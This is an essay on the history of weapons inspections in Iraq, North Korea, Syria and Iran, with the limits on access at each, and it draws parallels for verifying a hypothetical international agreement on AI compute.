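In August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's weapons industry, fled the country. His defection persuaded UNSCOM that Iraq was still hiding material, and UNSCOM began to inspect the organisations it thought were responsible. These included the Special Republican Guard, which also protected Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, so from Iraq's point of view the inspectors were now asking to see how his bodyguards worked.

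In March 1996 inspectors waited up to 17 hours to enter some sites, according to the White House. By the earlier labour figures, B could clear its 10,000-chip hall in 17 hours with 74 to 294 people working continuously. In June Iraq barred inspectors from five Republican Guard sites in and around Baghdad. The Security Council condemned the refusals on 12 June, and the next day Iraq turned away another team.

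Ekeus went to Baghdad and reached an agreement on 22 June. Iraq promised immediate access to all sites, and UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. In practice, at sites Iraq called sensitive, only a small group of inspectors, usually four, entered at first, and they waited for a senior Iraqi official to arrive. According to the Washington Institute, the United States and some allies complained that the rules were a concession.

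The rules for sensitive sites resemble managed access, but Iraq decided which sites were sensitive. During the June standoffs, American U-2 aircraft flying for UNSCOM photographed vehicles moving at security sites near the presidential areas. According to the White House, on 17 September 1997 inspectors waiting outside a site that Iraq had declared sensitive filmed guards carrying files, burning documents and emptying bins of ash into a river. UNSCOM later questioned whether a monitoring system should include such special rules at all.

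### Diplomats in the palaces, 1998

Iraq then claimed that inspectors had no right to enter Saddam's presidential sites, or could enter only under restrictions. The United States threatened to bomb Iraq, and on 23 February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, signed a memorandum with the Iraqi government. It allowed inspectors in, but they had to announce visits in advance, disclose who was on the team and bring a group of senior diplomats. Zanders and colleagues call this the effective end of UNSCOM, because Iraq could now bypass the inspectors and negotiate with Annan.

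The first visits began about a month after the memorandum. UNSCOM (1998) treated them as a baseline survey. The inspectors found that the Iraqis had emptied the buildings and that the sites outside Baghdad had no documents or computers. A month would also be ample time to remove the chips from B's hall.

On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped the disarmament inspections. On 14 November, after another threat of air strikes, it promised to co-operate again. A month later UNSCOM's second chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not kept its promise. The inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and UNSCOM never returned.

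### How Iraq hid its programmes

Türk and van Walsum (1999) passed UNSCOM's detailed reconstruction of Iraq's concealment to the Security Council in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands and Slovenia*. In spring 1991 a high-level committee that included the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, decided to declare only part of Iraq's weapons, mainly the older ones. Instructions from April 1991 survive for one plant, al-Atheer, which designed nuclear weapons. Its staff were to send documents to hiding places, alter the buildings, prepare cover stories and hold mock inspections.

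Several organisations took part in Iraq's concealment system. The Special Security Organization directed it and tracked the inspectors' movements, and convoys under its control could pass checkpoints without papers. The Special Republican Guard supplied vehicles. The foreign intelligence service bought parts abroad through front companies, and the military industry ministry knew which parts mattered. UNSCOM's later sources agreed that a small committee under Saddam's secretary made the main decisions.

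Two days after the Falluja convoy, Iraq formed another committee to deal with the weapons it had kept back. That summer it secretly destroyed many of them, although the Council had ordered it to destroy them under supervision. It admitted this only in March 1992, after UNSCOM indicated that it had evidence of retained weapons. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (1998) compared what Iraq had declared in 1991 with what it had held back.

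| Weapons | Declared in 1991 | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Warheads for chemical or biological agents | 30 | 45 |
| Operational missile launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical weapons, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | none | all |

Iraq said it had kept no written or visual record of the destruction because it had not expected to need proof. Workers blew up missiles and buried the pieces, melted components into ingots and threw gyroscope parts into rivers. They also planted fragments of ordinary warheads where they claimed to have destroyed special ones. At al-Alam, near Tikrit, Iraq said it had destroyed about 100 tonnes of missile components, but inspectors could account for only 12 tonnes.

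Some of the equipment escaped destruction. In July 1991 a major in the Special Republican Guard, Izzadin al-Majid, hid missile production equipment at his villa until the Guard collected it the following March. Iraq said it had sent ten vehicles to al-Alam that month, but UNSCOM counted more than 100 in aerial photographs, according to its briefing in *Iraq Concealment* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008). UNSCOM suspected that the others had carried more hidden equipment.

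The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to prevent this problem by banning the unsupervised destruction of AI chips. If B secretly broke up an illegal cluster after signing, it would have as much trouble as Iraq did showing that the chips no longer existed.

### What exposed the programmes

UNSCOM permanently monitored more than 300 sites, most of them declared by Iraq, using cameras, regular visits, import records and reports that Iraq had to file. This monitoring contributed to Iraq's first admission, on 1 July 1995, that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. Foreign suppliers had revealed that Iraq had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium, and Iraq could not explain the imports. UNSCOM attributed the admission to its own investigations and "irrefutable evidence", but its later briefing also described an implicit deal in which Aziz promised information in exchange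 for a favourable report on missiles and chemical weapons.

Kamal's defection five weeks later revealed much more. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and took inspectors to his chicken farm at Haidar, where they collected 150 crates of documents. These showed that Iraq had misled UNSCOM for four years and had run secret missile projects using staff and buildings that UNSCOM was monitoring. But security officers had seized the farm about ten days earlier, and photographs showed that several shipping containers had left shortly before the inspectors arrived. The crates held nothing from the defence ministry and nothing on how Iraq made its weapons.

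Laboratory tests on dug-up warhead fragments found traces of the nerve agent VX, which Iraq denied having put into weapons. Interviews with people who had helped with the concealment were useful even when officials had coached them. Late in 1995, UNSCOM discovered that Iraq was importing missile gyroscopes.

By comparison, the raids of 1996 to 1998 achieved little. UNSCOM reported that it regularly found files missing, rooms cleaned and computers purged, and it came to expect that Iraq would block a visit rather than let inspectors find anything banned. It also concluded that Iraq had learned to predict when and where many of the no-notice inspections would happen. Some raids found papers, such as the air force document, and refusals added to UNSCOM's evidence that Iraq was violating the inspection rules.

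UNSCOM still wanted to keep the right to inspect any site at short notice, since without it Iraq could have moved everything to undeclared buildings. It is hard to tell how much the threat of inspection deterred Iraq. For AI inspections, the gyroscope and growth medium cases suggest that A should spend at least as much effort on suppliers' records as on getting to the warehouse quickly. The purged computers are an even closer parallel, because B's staff could delete training logs just as Iraqi officials deleted computer files in 1997.

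### Intelligence agencies on the teams

Inspectors needed national intelligence to find hidden sites. Kay told the US Senate in October 1991 that his teams could not have operated without data from the United States and its allies (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*). In his later interview, Kay described briefings at an American and British facility in Bahrain, where he also reported what his teams had seen after some missions. He thought these reports made the next tips more accurate, since inspections had shown that much of the earlier intelligence was wrong.

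The inspection teams needed people who knew how to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA had very few. Governments lent experts from their weapons laboratories, which made some IAEA officials suspicious. The arrangement was open to abuse, because on the same visit an inspector could learn where Iraq hid missile parts and an intelligence officer could learn how Saddam's guards communicated.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American agents had worked undercover on UNSCOM teams and that Washington had used the inspections to help it eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The bombing a month earlier had hit buildings belonging to those forces. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the accusation was at least partly true. Defenders of UNSCOM could answer that Iraq's lies had made intelligence work necessary, and that the same units both hid weapons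 and guarded the president. But this didn't help the inspectors regain the trust of governments that had doubted them.

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended less intrusive inspections, as IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999) reported. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. The new commission's inspectors did not start work in Iraq until November 2002.

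An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty recruiting. Many of the people who can read a training log work for American or Chinese companies or governments, and the inspectors might visit military data centres. Paying inspectors from an international budget would help, but it would not prevent them from telling former employers what they had seen.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

When Iraq kept inspectors out, many governments concluded that it still had banned weapons. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, giving those weapons as their main public reason. To find the weapons, they then formed the Iraq Survey Group, which had about 1,500 people, including some former UN inspectors. The group could search wherever it liked, and the government that had obstructed UNSCOM no longer existed.

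Kay, who first led the search, doubted within weeks that Iraq had the large stocks American intelligence had described, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kay Says About-Face on Iraq Was ‘No Eureka Moment’*. By 2 October 2003 his group had found no chemical or biological weapons. Kay resigned in January 2004 and said the weapons did not exist.

Charles Duelfer, who had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman, succeeded David Kay as head of the Iraq Survey Group. The group's final report, published in autumn 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and the group found only a small number of old chemical munitions. Hussein Kamal had told UN interviewers in August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but governments paid more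 attention to what he said about Iraq's concealment.

The inspectors had been right that Iraq was lying. It had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995, along with missile projects, production equipment and documents, and it kept withholding records after that. But Iraq's obstruction in the later 1990s did not mean that it was hiding large stocks of weapons. Duelfer's group thought that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the expertise to restart his programmes, and that he was content to let Iran believe he still had the weapons. He also had reason to keep foreigners away from his bodyguards. Because Iraq had destroyed the weapons without witnesses, it had no good way to prove that they were gone.

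## North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993

Before 1991 Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. In February 1993 the IAEA asked North Korea to open two sites that it had not declared. The IAEA was relying on the ordinary rights in its agreement with the country, without a ceasefire resolution like the one that had supported its inspections in Iraq. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspection never took place.

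### A request from the inspectorate

States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty promise not to acquire them, and each signs a safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA check its nuclear material. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces North Korea's agreement, which follows the standard model. Article 73 allows "special inspections" to verify the special reports a state must file after unusual incidents, such as a possible loss of nuclear material. It also allows them to fill gaps when the IAEA considers a state's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate. In February 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors reaffirmed that special inspections could extend to places a state had not declared.

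A special inspection differs from a challenge inspection in that no state requests it. A government can give the IAEA satellite images, but the IAEA decides whether to ask for access and does so in its own name.

The IAEA can request a special inspection without anyone's approval, but it has little power to compel one. It must consult the state first, and Article 77 provides for access "in agreement with" that state. A state that objects can take the dispute to the Board or to arbitrators. The Board need not wait for this process to finish if it decides under Article 18 that access is "essential and urgent". If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council. The safeguards agreement sets no notice period for special inspections, no deadline for access and no rules for drawing a perimeter.

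### Plutonium and waste that did not match

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, described the case to the Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA, 1993). North Korea had joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May 1992 it declared its nuclear material. It said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. Separating plutonium from used fuel, called reprocessing, leaves large amounts of radioactive waste.

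Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. The mix of isotopes in each depends partly on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match, but these did not. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analysis also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times. Blix compared the samples to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be two more gloves somewhere. He could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

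The missing waste was easier to look for than the missing plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. For 8 kilograms, the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, that makes

8 × 200 = 1,600 cubic metres,

or more than half an Olympic swimming pool. In the AI example, the trained model corresponds to the plutonium, because B's staff could carry it out in a pocket, and the chips, transformers and cooling towers correspond to the waste. But B could remove the chips in a day or two with enough workers, whereas North Korea could not have moved that much radioactive waste so easily.

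The United States supplied satellite images that suggested where the waste might be. In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials visit a building near the reprocessing plant. They saw a single storey containing military equipment. Images taken during construction showed a lower storey, later hidden by landscaping, whose layout suggested a waste store. Other images showed North Korea covering a second site with earth, removing the road to it and planting trees and shrubs. That site looked much like the waste store at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

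Blix first asked, on 30 November, for another visit under an earlier invitation from North Korea's atomic energy minister, thinking this would be more acceptable than a formal request for a special inspection. North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that it could not then ignore information about the two sites.

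If the IAEA had started from the satellite images, North Korea could more easily have dismissed the request as an American accusation. An AI inspectorate would be in a similarly strong position if it found discrepancies in B's declared chips or electricity records before turning to A's images of the warehouse.

### From the request to the Security Council

| Date in 1993 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | The IAEA formally requests access to both sites, with permission to take samples |
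| 15 February | North Korea repeats that the sites are military and offers more talks |
| 25 February | The Board calls access essential and urgent and asks Blix to report within a month |
| 10 March | North Korea says it cannot consider receiving inspectors during a US-South Korean military exercise |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1 April | The Board finds North Korea in breach of its agreement and reports it to the Security Council |
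| 11 May | The Security Council calls on North Korea to reconsider |
| 11 June | North Korea suspends its withdrawal, a day before it would take effect |

The Board viewed the satellite images in a closed session at its February meeting. The US government had refused to share such images with the hosts in Iraq, but this time the governments on the Board could judge the evidence for themselves. They adopted the February and March resolutions without a vote.

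The treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it thinks its "supreme interests" are at risk. The IAEA insisted that its right to inspect lasted until the notice ran out, but it had no way to enforce that right. An AI agreement with the same notice period would give a state that wanted to escape an inspection three months to finish its training runs. The agreement could at least say that the notice period does not begin until inspectors have completed any inspection already requested.

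The Board found North Korea in breach 51 days after the formal request and 122 days after Blix first asked for the second visit. The IAEA probably lost little evidence at the two sites because of the delay, since much of the radioactivity in reprocessing waste lasts for decades. In 122 days, a cluster of 1,000 chips could complete ten training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each, under the assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft.

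### What the refusal proved

The Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. It did not find that North Korea had a bomb or state how much plutonium was missing. The refusal, together with the samples and the newly planted trees, made an innocent explanation hard to believe. An innocent government might also keep inspectors away from a military site, but the IAEA had said it was interested only in the space under the building's floor, and Blix had offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets. American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, an estimate that an inspection could have tested.

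The dispute left the IAEA with less information than it wanted, and North Korea accused the agency of taking sides. In February 1994 North Korea agreed to an inspection of its seven declared installations but not of the two suspected waste sites. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Agrees to Inspection of 7 Nuclear Sites* observed that this put the dispute back where it had been a year earlier. That spring North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor and refused to let inspectors set aside the rods that could have shown how the reactor had run, so the IAEA lost a separate way to estimate the missing plutonium.

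In June 1994 the United States considered sanctions and air strikes. North Korea had already warned that it might treat sanctions as an act of war. After former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the two governments negotiated the Agreed Framework and signed it on 21 October. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. North Korea would have to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities only after a significant part of the new reactors was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived.

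The new reactors never reached that stage. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) reported in December that North Korea was disabling the seals and cameras at its frozen facilities. North Korea then sent the inspectors home, again announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

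North Korea's refusal led to a formal finding against it, deeper isolation and the risk of war. But North Korea also kept inspectors out of the two sites and got a promise of reactors and oil, so critics could fairly say that the deal rewarded obstruction. The best defence of the deal is that the frozen plants could have produced far more plutonium than inspectors suspected North Korea of hiding, so stopping them mattered more than an accurate account of the past. Yongbyon produced no new plutonium for eight years, which was a substantial gain.

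Negotiators in an AI dispute might face the same choice. If B refused to open the warehouse but offered to shut down its known clusters under monitoring, A could slow B's future training by accepting, but it would not learn what B had already trained. If B had a finished model, this would be a worse deal than in North Korea's case, because B could copy the model without limit, while a few kilograms of plutonium make only one or two bombs.

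### Romania's invitation

The IAEA has carried out only one special inspection, in Romania in 1992, at the government's request, according to Crail in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. The new government wanted to clear up undeclared nuclear work from the time of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist dictator who fell in December 1989. Scientists had secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985.

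Romania's new leaders had no reason to protect Ceaușescu's secrets and could gain trust by revealing them. The case shows that special inspections work when the host government wants them to, but it provides little evidence of whether they work when a government is hiding its own programme.

### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The IAEA (2011) reported that by the end of October, Syria had cleared and levelled the site and removed or buried what was left. The United States briefed the IAEA on the building in April 2008, and inspectors visited the site that June. Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military installation. It refused access to three other sites that the IAEA linked to the building.

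Washington urged the next Director General, Yukiya Amano, to request a special inspection, but he did not, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Instead, he reported in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. On 9 June the Board found Syria in breach and referred it to the Security Council by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. China and Russia, which could veto any action by the Council, voted against.

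Some governments that abstained thought the evidence was not definitive, and one diplomat called the legal basis "fragile". Olli Heinonen and Bruno Pellaud, both former heads of the IAEA's safeguards department, told Crail that a special inspection would have strengthened the case. Heinonen, who had led the Syrian investigation, called such an inspection a logical step. Pellaud said that even a Syrian refusal would have given the referral "much more substance".

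According to Nuclear Engineering International, one of the IAEA secretariat's two reasons for not asking was the possibility that inspectors would find little. This is the fear of a clean result that probably discouraged requests under the chemical convention. Pellaud's point changes the earlier calculation, because a host may refuse. Let r be the chance of a refusal and R its value to the side asking. With the other letters as before, a request is worthwhile if

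rR + (1 − r)(pG − (1 − p)L) > C.

Suppose that inspectors who got in would have a 30% chance of finding proof, and that a clean result would do as much harm as proof would do good. Suppose also that a refusal would be half as valuable as proof, and that the drawbacks of asking would be a fifth as large as the benefit of proof. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a refusal is above two thirds. North Korea's refusal and Syria's rejection of visits to the three sites suggest that the chance in Syria was high.

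The value of a refusal, R, depends on the rules. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, B could lawfully block an inspection in the Council, so R would be close to zero. If the other figures stayed the same, A would then lose by requesting an inspection, however likely B was to refuse.

The IAEA was probably also cautious because its only contested request for a special inspection had ended with North Korea threatening to leave the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment noted that many non-aligned countries no longer trusted the secretariat to judge compliance. A Director General who requests a special inspection accuses a member state on the IAEA's behalf, and needs the Board's support if that state refuses. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to some undeclared places without such an accusation, but Syria had not accepted it.

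### Syria and Iran in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA gained access to the Syrian sites after Assad fell, without a special inspection. In August 2026 Syria's new authorities led inspectors to Dair Alzour, where workers were excavating the reactor, and to an undisclosed site. The inspectors saw 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, according to La Nación's *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*. The IAEA also found a plant where Syria had made the reactor's fuel. On 9 September the Board ended the case by consensus.

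The evidence survived underground for nearly 19 years, but it has not settled what the Syrian reactor was for. Zappei (2026) reported in *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* that Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, saw no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and thought the reactor might have been meant to supply plutonium to North Korea.

On the same day, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The main issue was Iran's failure to explain uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran had also kept inspectors out of the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

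The IAEA does not appear to have requested a special inspection in Iran in 2025 or 2026. Most of the places it wants to visit are declared facilities, where it already has a right of access, so a special inspection would add little. One exception is a declared enrichment plant whose exact location the IAEA did not know, according to its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Six days later the Board adopted a resolution under the same title that called access "essential and urgent", the words it had used against North Korea in 1993. The Board could therefore put the same legal pressure on Iran without a special inspection.

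A special inspection could still become useful if Iran reported what had happened to its nuclear material. Rauf (2025) points out in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that Iran must file a special report on any incident that may have caused a loss of material. Article 73 would let inspectors verify such a report. Before the bombing, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the IAEA no longer knows where it is.

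Iran's ambassador said in September that the war made inspections impossible. North Korea had made a similar argument in 1993, citing a military exercise, but Iran's sites had been attacked, and the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors in June 2025 for their safety. In November 2026 the IAEA asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility.

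## Iran and the 24-day limit on access disputes

The special inspection that North Korea refused in 1993 had no deadline, so the dispute over access could have continued indefinitely. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited such disputes to 24 days. Iran negotiated the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted restrictions on its nuclear programme, some lasting up to 25 years, and the others lifted sanctions in return.

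### How the 24 days ran

The UN Security Council (2016) circulated the deal's text with its Resolution 2231. The access rules, in section Q of the first annex, applied to places that Iran had not declared. If the IAEA suspected that such a place hid nuclear material or work that the deal forbade, it first had to tell Iran why and ask for an explanation. If the explanation was not good enough, the IAEA could request access in writing, which started the 24-day period.

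Iran could then let the inspectors in or propose another way to settle the matter. If the two sides had not found a satisfactory arrangement within 14 days, the dispute went to the Joint Commission, which had eight members: Iran, the six powers and the European Union. The commission had seven days to consult and act. If it could not reach a consensus, five votes were enough to "advise on the necessary means" of resolving the IAEA's concerns. Iran then had three days to comply, so the whole dispute could last at most

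14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days.

The limit left some room for delay. Section Q set no deadline for the questions and explanations that came before the written request, and Iran could have asked for weeks where the IAEA got its information. The text also did not clearly say how long the two sides could take to try an alternative to a visit if it failed to settle the question. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* got its higher total by including the deal's general procedure for complaints. But a government would have needed that procedure only after Iran had ignored the commission, which would already have put Iran in breach.

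The commission also did not have to choose a visit. The "necessary means" could have been documents, photographs or samples from somewhere nearby.

### Notice under the Additional Protocol

The 24-day limit was the longest Iran could delay access. It is easy to confuse with the 24 hours in the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's agreement on wider access, which Iran promised to apply under the deal. The protocol requires the IAEA to give at least 24 hours' notice before a visit.

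The protocol's model text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), requires the IAEA to give written notice with reasons, and inspectors may enter only during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. If they are already inspecting a declared site, they can ask to see any other place on it at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, which would leave the state little time to clear another building there.

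The rules are weaker for undeclared places that the IAEA picks itself. Inspectors may go there to take environmental samples, such as soil or swabs from a wall. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't resolve the question. A state that is "unable" to let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at neighbouring locations or by other means. If an AI agreement copied this rule, inspectors could swab the walls of B's warehouse, but they would learn nothing about its computers from the samples.

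The protocol has no deadline for settling a dispute. A state can refuse inspectors access and still be disputing the request a year later. The IAEA can then only take the matter to its Board, as it did over North Korea. Section Q added a deadline without replacing the protocol, so the IAEA could still ask for a visit at 24 hours' notice.

Many critics had expected stronger access rights. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* noted that experts from both American parties had wanted inspectors to go "anytime/anywhere", and that the April 2015 outline of the deal had required Iran to let the IAEA investigate suspicious sites. The United States had dropped its demand for anytime/anywhere inspections in the missile and chemical weapons talks once they would have applied to American sites. Iran had no matching right to inspect anyone, so this time Washington could ask for more without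 opening its own bases.

### Five votes out of eight

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five of the commission's eight votes, so together they could outvote Iran, Russia and China, as NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal* pointed out. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, added that the IAEA had no comparable way to force access under any other international instrument.

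This was an approval vote, and the Western side had no votes to spare. Suppose that each of its five members had a 90% chance of supporting an inspection, independently of the others, and that Iran, Russia and China never did. The chance of getting all five votes would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Allies would probably vote together more often than that, but one government that doubted the intelligence could have stopped the process by abstaining.

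INSS, an Israeli research institute, noted that only the IAEA could start the procedure, and that the IAEA, Iran or the powers could each derail it. If American intelligence had found a suspicious building, Washington would have had to persuade the IAEA to ask about it before any time limit began to run.

The deal was stronger on enforcement. If Iran defied the commission, any of the powers could complain to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return.

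This mechanism, known as snapback, would work even against a permanent member of the Security Council. If an AI agreement gave the member benefits that lapsed unless the Council renewed them, the member could not use its veto to keep them. But the benefits would have to be valuable enough that losing them would matter to the member.

### Whether uranium outlasts cleaning

While reviewing the deal in the summer of 2015, members of the US Congress argued over whether Iran could clean a site in 24 days. The energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist who had helped negotiate the deal, said that Iran could not hide work with nuclear material. Environmental sampling can detect microscopic particles that remain in cracks and dust after a thorough cleaning. Uranium also does not decay quickly, as the xenon from a nuclear test does, because its main natural isotopes have half-lives of hundreds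 of thousands to billions of years.

Olli Heinonen, the former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, objected that a fixed delay would lower the chance of detection at small undeclared sites, where inspectors were already weakest. David Albright, a physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, listed activities that Iran might move within 24 days, including testing high explosives for a weapon and making centrifuge parts in a small workshop. Inspectors would find no traces of uranium in a workshop that had never handled it.

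Defenders of the deal could answer that Iran would have struggled to supply a hidden plant. The deal let the IAEA monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its centrifuge rotor tubes for 20, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed secret sources of both. Tracking AI chips from the factory relies on the same reasoning, which holds as long as the inspectors' initial inventory is complete.

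The argument did not apply to weapons design. Section T of the annex banned work that could help Iran build a nuclear explosive, including computer models that simulate one, but it did not say how inspectors would check. Such a simulation is the closest thing in the deal to a banned training run, because it also exists only as data on a computer. Neither the particles Moniz described nor the monitoring of rotors would have revealed a simulation.

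### What inspectors found at six sites

The IAEA has investigated six suspected sites in Iran where the authorities delayed access, cleaned up the site, or both. Its reports over two decades can be used to test the two positions.

| Site | Delay before sampling | Cleaning | What the samples showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Tehran | about 6 months in 2003 | rooms renovated | low-enriched and highly enriched uranium |
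| Lavisan-Shian, Tehran | a few weeks in 2004 | buildings already razed and soil removed | no nuclear material |
| Parchin, near Tehran | about 3½ years, 2012 to 2015 | building altered and ground around it stripped | two particles of processed natural uranium |
| Turquzabad, Tehran | about 5 months after Israel named it in 2018 | containers already removed | processed uranium |
| Varamin, near Tehran | about 7 months in 2020 | most buildings demolished by 2004 | processed uranium |
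| "Marivan", near Abadeh | about 7 months in 2020 | part of the site cleared from 2019 | processed uranium |

The Kalaye Electric case best supports Moniz's argument. Iran admitted in early 2003 that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but said it had never tested centrifuges with uranium. Iran let inspectors visit from March but not take samples until August, when they noticed considerable changes to the premises. The samples still contained enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas, using less than two kilograms.

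The traces had survived six months and a renovation, so 24 days would hardly have been enough to remove them. But the IAEA later judged that most of the highly enriched uranium it found in Iran had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge components from abroad, so Albright's concern still applied to a workshop that handled only new parts.

At Lavisan-Shian, Iran went much further than renovation, demolishing a whole research site between the summer of 2003 and the spring of 2004 and removing the soil. Inspectors who sampled the ground in June 2004 found no nuclear material, but the IAEA said that the demolition would have made detection very difficult. Satellite images had shown that the buildings were gone, and their removal became a reason to keep asking questions.

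Parchin is the best evidence for Heinonen and Albright's argument. In early 2012 the IAEA asked to see a building at this military complex that it suspected had held a large steel chamber for explosive tests. Iran refused, and over the next few years satellite images showed it altering the building and scraping away the soil. In September 2015, in the first months of the deal, Iranian staff took samples while the IAEA monitored them. The building was empty, and the samples contained two uranium particles, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The IAEA said that Iran's activities had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

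The particles at the last three sites had more consequences. Inspectors visited Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and "Marivan" in 2020 under the Additional Protocol, and found uranium particles produced by human activity at all three (IAEA 2025). At Turquzabad, a warehouse that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had described at the United Nations, the containers were gone before inspectors arrived. The particles showed that nuclear material had probably been there, but not where it had gone. Inspectors would face the same problem at B's emptied hall.

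Inspectors also had to establish how the particles had got there. At "Marivan", where the IAEA believed Iran had conducted explosive tests, Iran suggested that the particles came from an old mining operation, and the IAEA stopped asking about them in 2023. But in its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency said that Iran still had no technically credible explanation for Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) highlighted the agency's new assessment that all four sites under investigation since 2019 were connected to missing nuclear material.

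Iran rejected the report in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, which argued that nobody had evidence of diversion to military purposes and that the open questions posed no proliferation risk.

On this record, Moniz was right about uranium. At four of the six sites it clearly survived delays far longer than 24 days, and only complete demolition seems to have removed it. Heinonen and Albright were probably right about other work, although Parchin shows only what Iran could remove in three and a half years, not in 24 days. The record also covers only sites that somebody noticed, so a small workshop that Iran cleaned quickly and well would not be in the table.

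AI training resembles the work that worried the critics, since 24 days would be ample time to remove both the files and the chips. An AI agreement could likewise set one deadline for the whole dispute, including the council's deliberation, but that deadline would have to be measured in hours.

### Why nobody ran the clock

The IAEA does not appear to have taken a dispute through every stage of section Q. Its requests to Iran in 2019 and 2020 relied on the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. The Carnegie Endowment explained that the IAEA kept its own legal authority because it was not a party to the deal.

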